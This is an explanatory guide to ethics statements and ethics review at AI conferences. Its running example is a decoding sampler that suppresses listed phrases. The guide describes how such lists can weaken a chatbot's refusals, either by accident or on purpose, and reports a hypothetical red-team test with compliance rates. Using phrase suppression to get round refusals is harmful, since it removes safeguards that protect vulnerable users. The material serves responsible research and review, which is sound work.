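This draft gives a reviewer almost nothing to check, though all of it may be true. The first sentence describes the authors' intention and perhaps the design, but a reader could mistake it for a test result. The warning about bad actors would apply to almost any text software, so it doesn't identify a risk specific to this work. "Responsible use" means little unless the authors name a use to avoid or a precaution to take.

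The last sentence is about a different topic. Research without human subjects can still hurt people after publication, and ACL Rolling Review warns that even research approved by an ethics board still needs to discuss societal impact. The draft also omits the most important fact about the sampler, that users can replace the list.

A better version needs results, so the team has to do more work before rewriting it:

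> This sampler steers a language model away from phrases on a list. We built it to reduce clichés in fiction, but users can replace our list with their own. A company might adopt the sampler for its prose and unknowingly weaken its chatbot's refusals, which could harm users in distress. Someone with an open-weight model might also write a list to weaken refusals on purpose. To check for accidental weakening, we sent 1,000 harmful requests in English to two open-weight models without a classifier filter. At the default ban strength of 0.4, the harmful compliance rate went from 4.0% to 4.4% on Model A (95% confidence interval for the difference: −0.7 to 1.5 percentage points) and from 7.1% to 7.0% on Model B (−1.4 to 1.2). A colleague from outside the project also spent two days writing lists intended to weaken refusals. The most effective one raised Model A's rate to 6.2%, and a public phrase-blocking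 tool reached 6.0% with the same list. A more skilled person might achieve more. We have not tested other models, other languages or classifier filters. We are releasing the code and our list of clichés, but not our colleague's lists or any harmful completions. Reviewers may ask to see a sample. We sent our results to both models' developers on 3 June 2026, 105 days before submission. One replied and did not ask for a delay, and the other had not replied by 1 September. We recommend that companies test their own model's refusals before adopting the sampler.

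This version is well under a page long. A reviewer can now disagree with it on specific points, for example by arguing that two days was too short or that the team should have tested a third model. The original draft gave reviewers nothing specific to dispute, which may be one reason authors find vague statements attractive.

The results at the default strength don't rule out a rise of 1.5 points on Model A, so the authors give the interval in the statement and don't claim that the sampler leaves refusals intact. The comparison with the public tool suggests that the sampler adds little for someone who wants to misuse it, but the gap of 0.2 points is only 2 requests in 1,000, too few to show which tool is worse. The authors also acknowledge that a determined user can weaken refusals with this sampler, which the sentence about not targeting safety filters had obscured.

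If the default list had raised Model A's rate from 4% to 8%, that result would belong in the first paragraph and in the abstract, since many people who install the sampler will read nothing else. The authors should also say what they changed in response, such as the default ban strength. If they had run no tests, they could still make the statement more useful than the first draft by keeping the description of the risks, stating that the effect on refusals is unknown, and advising companies to measure it.

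The statement needs small changes for each venue. At ICLR it can go before the references as it stands, and at ICML it can serve as the impact statement. A NeurIPS author short of space could put the risks and the main result in the body of the paper, move the details to an appendix, and direct readers to both in the checklist. For ACL Rolling Review, the author should give the section number when answering the question about risks. Submissions to all four are anonymous, so authors should leave out the name of any ethics board that approved the work and check that links to code don't identify them.

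Some papers need much less. Lent and colleagues' ethics statement is three sentences long. Their survey analysed published papers and information about the papers' authors, so they confirm that the data licences allowed this and give the case number of their university's approval. A longer discussion of malicious use would have added little.

### When "not applicable" is a fair answer

In the NeurIPS instructions, N/A can mean that a question is not applicable or that the information is not available. The notes under each question define it more narrowly, and the author should follow those notes when answering.

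| Checklist question | What N/A means | When it suits a decoding paper |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Code of Ethics | The authors have not reviewed the Code | Never, since they can read it before answering |
| 10. Broader impacts | The work has no societal impact | When the method leaves the model's output unchanged, or the paper is purely theoretical |
| 11. Safeguards | The paper poses no such risks | When the authors release no data or model with a high risk of misuse |
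| 14 and 15. Human participants | The work involved no crowdworkers or human subjects | When nobody took part in a study or did paid rating |

NeurIPS considers it reasonable for a broader impacts statement to point out that improving the quality of a generative model could help people make deepfakes for disinformation. It does not require a paper on a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks to mention that the algorithm could help people train deepfake models faster. Most new samplers belong with the first case, because they change the text that readers receive.

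Some decoding methods are closer to the optimisation algorithm. Suppose a method makes a model write twice as fast but provably leaves the probability of every possible answer unchanged. It can't make refusals rarer, although it makes all output, including spam, cheaper to produce. An author could defend N/A with a justification such as "The method changes speed only, and Section 3 proves that the distribution of outputs stays the same." If the proof relies on an approximation, the author should test refusals and discuss the result instead.

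The question about safeguards needs a separate judgement because it concerns releases with a high risk of misuse. A researcher who releases only the code for a sampler that produces varied prose can fairly answer N/A if a refusal test finds no problems. The team with the phrase-suppressing sampler could also defend N/A, but "yes" would be more informative because the team withheld the lists its colleague wrote. N/A would be wrong for a researcher who releases a trained model whose refusals are clearly weaker than the original's.

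A published checklist from another field shows how the answers can go wrong. In *A Scalable, Causal, and Energy Efficient Framework for Neural Decoding*, Mentzelopoulos, Asmanis and colleagues (2025) present a program that predicts cursor movement from recordings of monkeys' brain activity. ("Decoding" here means interpreting brain signals, not choosing tokens.) They hope such programs will one day help patients control computers and prosthetic limbs. On safeguards they answer N/A, saying they see no foreseeable potential for misuse. That answer is defensible for a small program trained on public recordings of monkeys reaching for targets.

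Their answer on broader impacts is less convincing. They answer "yes" when asked whether the paper discusses both positive and negative impacts, but then explain that they discussed no negative ones because they know of none. "No", with the same explanation, would have been more accurate, and NeurIPS would not normally reject a paper for it. According to the notes to the question, authors should also consider harm from incorrect results. A program that misreads a patient's intention could move a prosthetic limb the wrong way, so Mentzelopoulos and colleagues could have named at least one risk without speculating about malicious users.

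## How conferences and institutions review the research

An ethics statement affects a conference's decision only if somebody reads it critically. Technical reviewers do most of this reading. They also judge whether a paper is sound and new, and may refer ethical concerns to specialists. A paper on a decoding method may therefore get an ethics review only if one of its few technical reviewers happens to consider whether the method affects a model's refusals.

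### A flagged paper at NeurIPS 2026

Suppose a paper on a phrase-suppressing sampler, submitted to NeurIPS in 2026, included the sentence "our method does not target safety filters" but no refusal test. The NeurIPS (2026) timetable for the evaluations and datasets track, which follows the main track's dates, set 25 June as the deadline for technical reviews. Any reviewer, or the area chair overseeing them, could flag the paper for a possible breach of the Code of Ethics.

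Flagged papers go to an ethics review committee. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) asked each ethics reviewer to take up to five papers, in a main period from 6 to 20 July or an emergency period from 22 July to 13 August. Ethics reviewers don't see the authors' names. As NeurIPS described it in 2024, their main task is to confirm or disprove the concern behind the flag. They also look for concerns that the technical reviewers missed, and they may conclude that there is no problem. If there is a risk, they judge whether the authors' precautions are sufficient, but the paper doesn't have to remove the risk completely.

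The committee can recommend anything from an extra paragraph to new experiments. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that in many cases the 2021 ethics reviewers recommended only more discussion, and that in others they recommended further experiments, a different dataset or limits on distributing code. For the sampler, an ethics reviewer might recommend a refusal test and a lower default ban strength.

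Authors could read their reviews from 22 July and respond until 27 July. They could write up to 10,000 characters in reply to each review and include new results, but could not upload a revised paper. Authors who had already run a refusal test could report it there, while others had five days to run one, or possibly less if the ethics review arrived during the emergency period. NeurIPS promises authors a chance to answer late reviews, but not enough time to run an experiment first.

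Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but the technical reviewers and area chair take their comments into account when making a recommendation. The program chairs, who run the review process, may reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality. (The 2023 NeurIPS guidelines gave this power to area chairs.) NeurIPS reserves such rejections for gross violations, and in past cases it gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. An untested assurance about safety filters would fall far short of a gross violation.

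Ethics can also affect the decision through ordinary scores. On the 2026 NeurIPS review form, the top two of six scores require "no unaddressed ethical considerations", and the form lists incompletely addressed ethical considerations as a possible reason for a score of 2. A technical reviewer can therefore lower a paper's score over ethics without flagging the paper. No ethics reviewer then sees it, and it does not appear in the statistics on flags.

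NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, and an ethics review becomes public only if an accepted paper's authors choose to release it. This protects people from suspicion over a mistaken flag, but an ethics reviewer who receives a paper on a sampling method usually can't look up how others handled a similar one.

### ICML's categories and security committees

A reviewer who flags a paper at ICML explains the concern in detail and selects the kinds of expertise the ethics reviewer should have. None of the headings for these kinds of expertise mentions safety filters.

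| Heading on ICML's form | Example or typical concern | Fit with weakened refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | Hiring algorithms | Only if some groups or languages lose more protection |
| Inappropriate applications and impact | Weapons, human rights | Partial |
| Responsible research practice | Consent, approval by an ethics board | Only for people who rate harmful text |
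| Privacy and security | Personally identifiable information | In name, but not by its example |
| Legal compliance | Copyright, data protection | Rare |
| Research integrity | Plagiarism, fraud | None |
| Other | None given | Good, if the reviewer explains the concern |

The headings that reviewers select help determine who reads a submission, so a poor choice can send a paper on a sampling method to an expert on consent forms. ICML (2026) lets reviewers select several headings. For a decoding method, the best choice is "Privacy and Security" and "Other", with a note that the paper needs a reader who understands refusal tests.

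Security conferences draw on a different pool of experts. In its 2023 call for papers, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy described a research ethics committee of program committee members who examined papers that reviewers had flagged and could suggest rejection to the chairs. Security researchers are used to asking whether the affected company knows about a flaw, but they may know less about how much a model's refusals vary from run to run. A decoding paper would therefore benefit from one reviewer who works in security and one who works on language models.

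*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) recommends a separate ethics committee that includes experts on human subjects, privacy, security and philosophy. The alternatives are to assign ethics review to technical reviewers, who would all need training, or to area chairs, who may already have too many papers. With a separate committee, only its members need in-depth training, but an extra round of review can delay decisions.

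### A procedure for reviewing a decoding paper

The reviewer should first decide whether the assurance concerns the authors' intentions, the design, a test result or resistance to misuse by others. If the wording is ambiguous, the reviewer can ask the authors which of these they meant.

Each claim needs a different check. For a design claim, the reviewer can search the default phrase list in the submitted code for expressions that are common in refusals. NeurIPS does not require reviewers to read supplementary material, but this search takes only a few minutes. A reviewer who also runs the code should do so in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, because the conference does not vet submissions' code. For a claim about test results, the reviewer should check that the authors compared the same models on the same requests, and that the confidence interval supports their wording.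 A claim that the method resists misuse needs evidence from people who tried to misuse it.

Submissions are confidential, so a reviewer who lacks the expertise can't forward the paper to a friend in security. NeurIPS does allow external reviewers who are formally invited through its review system. If the concern is ethical and not just technical, the reviewer can also get help by flagging the paper.

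The reviewer should check the planned release separately from the paper, because the paper may recommend a mild setting while the code uses a stronger one, or the archive may contain lists that the authors wrote to test misuse and forgot to remove. The reviewer can then decide what changes to request.

| What the reviewer finds | Proportionate request | Flag for ethics review? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampler, broad assurance, no test | Narrow the wording or add a small refusal test | No |
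| Little change in a test on one model | State the model, settings and uncertainty beside the claim | No |
| Clear weakening, with a safer default and a warning | Confirm that affected developers know | Only if the precautions are hard to judge |
| Clear weakening and no precautions | Safer default, warning and notice to developers | Yes |
| A published list designed to suppress refusals | Remove the list, or justify it and offer a defence | Yes |

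Both conferences encourage reviewers to explain what would change their evaluation. For the first row of the table, a reviewer might write:

> The paper says that the sampler "does not target safety filters". The default list supports this as a statement about design, but readers may think it means that refusals stay the same, which the paper does not test. I would accept either a statement that the effect is unknown or a comparison of the harmful compliance rate with and without the sampler on at least one chat model. If a test shows a clear rise, I would also want a lower default strength and a warning in the code.

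The reviewer asks for one sentence or one experiment and lets the authors choose. Asking for tests on ten models in six languages would be excessive unless the paper claimed safety across all of them.

### Whether accidental weakening calls for a defence

The 2023 guidelines for NeurIPS reviewers give the example of a new adversarial attack, a technique designed to make a system fail. Such an attack could give malicious people too much power, so reviewers should expect the paper to include defences or other mitigations, as is usual in computer security. It is less clear whether this expectation applies to a sampler that was built to produce better prose and weakens refusals only as a side effect.

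The case for including such samplers is that the code weakens refusals for anyone who downloads it, and the resulting harm is the same whether or not the author intended it. The security passage in the NeurIPS Code of Ethics also applies regardless of intention, since it covers any risk that an application could open a vulnerability.

One objection to requiring authors to invent a defence when they measure a rise in harmful compliance is that a specialist in creative writing may not know how to build one. Another is that the rule could discourage testing, because authors who never ran the test would have an easier time in review than those who did.

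A sensible rule would depend on how much a sampler weakens refusals compared with public tools. If it weakens them clearly more, reviewers should expect a mitigation, but a simple one would be enough, such as a lower default setting or a check that preserves refusals. If the effect is about the same, reporting it should be enough. Authors who have no results should have to run a test or say that they haven't, so that they gain nothing by avoiding one.

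When a harmful application is incidental to a paper's contribution, the same guidelines also give authors the option of replacing it with a harmless one while still mentioning the possible misuse. NeurIPS gives the extreme example of classifying birds instead of people's ethnicity. Authors who demonstrate phrase suppression on refusals only because the result is striking could demonstrate it on clichés instead.

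### Flags and outcomes since 2020

NeurIPS piloted ethics review in 2020. Its program chairs sent ethics advisers 13 papers that had strong technical reviews but had been flagged for ethical concerns. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data.

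From 2021, ethics reviewers considered flagged papers whether or not the conference was likely to accept them, and the numbers grew.

| Year | Submissions | Flagged papers | Share | Ethics reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | 105 |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% | 128 |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% | 396 |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% | 377 |
| 2025 | 21,575 | Not reported | Not reported | 641 |

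The figures come from Bengio and colleagues for 2021 and from NeurIPS conference reports (2023, 2024, 2025) for later years. The 2021 row covers only the main track, and the 2022 count is uncertain. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) gives 500 flagged papers instead of 474. It also gives the number of ethics reviewers that year.

Ethics reviewers' workload rose sharply in 2024. If every flagged paper had received two ethics reviews, as the organisers planned in 2021, reviewers would have written an average of about 2.5 reviews each in 2023 and 5.1 in 2024, slightly more than the limit of five.

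Few ethics flags led to rejection. In 2021, NeurIPS accepted eight main-track papers subject to ethical conditions, and all eight met them. It rejected another because the authors could not have made the necessary changes in time. In 2022, the ethics chairs confirmed problems in 31 of 81 flagged papers from the datasets track and considered four severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. The reports for 2023 and 2024 give no outcomes.

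The *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) of ACL, which runs language conferences, record 391 flagged papers. After the ethics chairs' initial check, 75 of these, about a fifth, needed a full ethics review. The committee found no issue in one, minor issues in 24 and major issues in 27, and recommended rejecting four.

None of these reports includes a count of flags about safety filters. In the NeurIPS main track, flags for "privacy and security" rose from 63 in 2022 to 91 in 2023. Some of the increase is probably because 2023 was the first year reviewers had to name an area.

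### How often reviewers agree

NeurIPS tested the consistency of its reviews in 2021 by sending 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that only 3 were the same. If the committees had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been:

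23 × 22 ÷ 882 = 0.57 papers

The committees agreed about five times as often as chance would predict, so the flags carried some information, but when one committee flagged a paper, the other usually did not. Among all submissions that year, a single reviewer was responsible for 97% of the flagged papers.

Specialists agreed more often. Bengio and colleagues' percentages for papers with two ethics reviews imply that both reviewers saw an ethical issue in about 39% of papers, neither did in about 35%, and they disagreed about the other 26%. They therefore agreed on about 74% of papers, whereas two people guessing at the same overall rates would agree on about 50%. The reviewers also often disagreed about whether the authors had adequately acknowledged an issue.

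Reviewers have sometimes flagged papers for reasons that had little to do with ethics. In 2021, a few flagged papers because they disliked the presentation. In 2022, Luccioni and colleagues found that 115 of 419 flagged main-track papers had no category selected, and a manual check found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of those 115. ICML and ACL Rolling Review now require reviewers to explain each flag in writing, which should prevent some of these mistakes.

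### What authors change after a flag

An ethics review might influence research even if it rarely leads to rejection. To study this, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, collected 47,893 submissions to ICLR, which makes its reviews public. The number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. The researchers looked for later versions of the flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn, and confirmed 446 matches by reading both versions.

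Of these later versions, 217 had no changes related to the concern. Another 153 had mainly changes in wording, such as an added limitation. Only 76, or 17%, had changes in methods or procedures, such as a new safety evaluation, restricted access to data or approval from an institutional review board. The researchers also read 25 complete review histories and found that some authors made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection.

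These results are discouraging, but they don't prove that 83% of authors ignored valid criticism. Many flags are mistaken, and authors are then right to leave the method alone. If a decoding paper gave a broader assurance than its evidence supported, a change of wording may be exactly what the reviewer requested. The study also excludes projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, and it has no comparison group to show how often authors change their methods without one. Only three researchers agreed to interviews.

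The sample excludes papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors had a stronger reason to cooperate. All eight papers that NeurIPS conditionally accepted in 2021 met their conditions. Eight is a small number, but the contrast suggests that authors are more likely to comply with a request when publication depends on it.

### Review before funding and inside companies

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review examines projects before the research begins. Applicants to a university AI funding programme describe the possible harms of their project and how they would reduce them. A panel from several disciplines comments on these descriptions, and applicants receive the money only after they complete the process. In a 2021 article on the first year, Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported that the panel had considered 41 proposals and that dual use was among its most common concerns. Of the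 researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design.

That figure comes from the participants' own accounts, and some may have wanted to please the people who controlled their funding. The timing is still a clear advantage because a panel can ask for a refusal test while the budget and experiments can still change. But a proposal for "more varied text generation" may not yet specify a method, and many samplers can be developed without a grant.

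Companies disclose much less about their publication reviews. Luccioni and colleagues mention that Microsoft and DeepMind started internal ethics reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as a reason, but they don't describe how the reviews work. Most other information comes from journalists. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on certain sensitive topics. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One employee told the newspaper that the company had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, while a person close to DeepMind said it did not block papers about security flaws.

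If a company doesn't publish its criteria for reviewing papers or the number it blocks, outsiders can't tell whether the review protects the public, the company's reputation or its lead over competitors. The company could publish how many papers it blocks each year for each reason, such as misuse, trade secrets or legal risk, without revealing any paper's contents.

### Preprints, security expertise and human subjects

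Conference review often comes too late to affect the release of a sampler. NeurIPS allows authors to post a preprint with their names on it before or during review, and they can release the code at the same time. By July, an ethics reviewer may be recommending a safer default for a package that thousands of people have already installed. The reviewer may not know the package is in use, because the rules forbid reviewers to search for the authors' identities. The review can still improve the final paper and later versions of the code.

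Ethics review also suffers from a shortage of security knowledge. Of the 105 ethics reviewers at NeurIPS in 2021, 92 had expertise in discrimination and bias, but only 34 had expertise in "privacy and security", even though reviewers flagged more papers for the second category (51) than for the first (34). The form gave consent as its example of "privacy and security", so even fewer reviewers may have known about attacks on software. Yet Bengio and colleagues list poor disclosure of security vulnerabilities among that year's recurring problems.

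Institutional review boards can miss a problem even when an experiment affects people outside the research team. In 2021, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota faced protests over an experiment in which they sent deliberately flawed code to the volunteers who maintain the Linux operating system. The university's board had determined that this was not human research, although the experiment took up the volunteers' time without their consent. The researchers withdrew their paper, which the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy had accepted. A sampler study usually has no human subjects, so it is even further from a board's usual work.

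Requiring board approval would therefore do little for decoding papers. It would also be unfair, because Luccioni and colleagues note that access to such boards varies greatly between countries.

### Proposed remedies and their costs

Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier ethics flags confidentially when they resubmit a paper. An independent ethics reviewer would then check the concern without showing the old reviews to the new reviewers. This would make it harder for authors to drop a promise after rejection, but they would also have to disclose mistaken flags at each new conference. Limiting disclosure to concerns that an ethics reviewer had confirmed would avoid much of that harm.

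They also propose an early ethics submission before the full paper. This could prompt someone developing a sampler to plan a refusal test while there is still time to run it. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 submissions. Checking each for ten minutes would take about 3,600 hours, or nearly six hours for each of that year's 641 ethics reviewers. A short question on the abstract form, with human follow-up only for certain answers, would take less time.

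A conference could reduce the work of ethics review by reviewing only papers that it intends to accept. NeurIPS accepted 16% of the papers flagged in 2021, so this would have cut the load from 265 papers to about 42. Bengio and colleagues rejected the idea because they wanted every author to benefit from the feedback. In the ICLR study, however, few authors with rejected papers changed their methods, which weakens that argument. Reviewing fewer papers would leave time to check that authors had kept their promises, but the review would come later and might delay publication.

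Bengio and colleagues recommend searching automatically for papers that reviewers overlook. The NeurIPS chairs already ran keyword searches in 2021 and 2022 for subjects such as surveillance and facial recognition. A search for "sampling" would match a large share of machine-learning papers, so finding decoding research would require narrower terms and somebody to read the results.

The easiest change would be to add "weakened safeguards" to the list of concerns on the flagging form, with one example about refusals. This would remind technical reviewers of the risk and direct papers to people who can assess it. Reviewers would also flag more papers, some unnecessarily, and ACL Rolling Review warns that excessive flagging burdens reviewers and can delay valuable research. An initial check by the ethics chairs, like the one at ACL, could remove most of the unnecessary flags before a full review.
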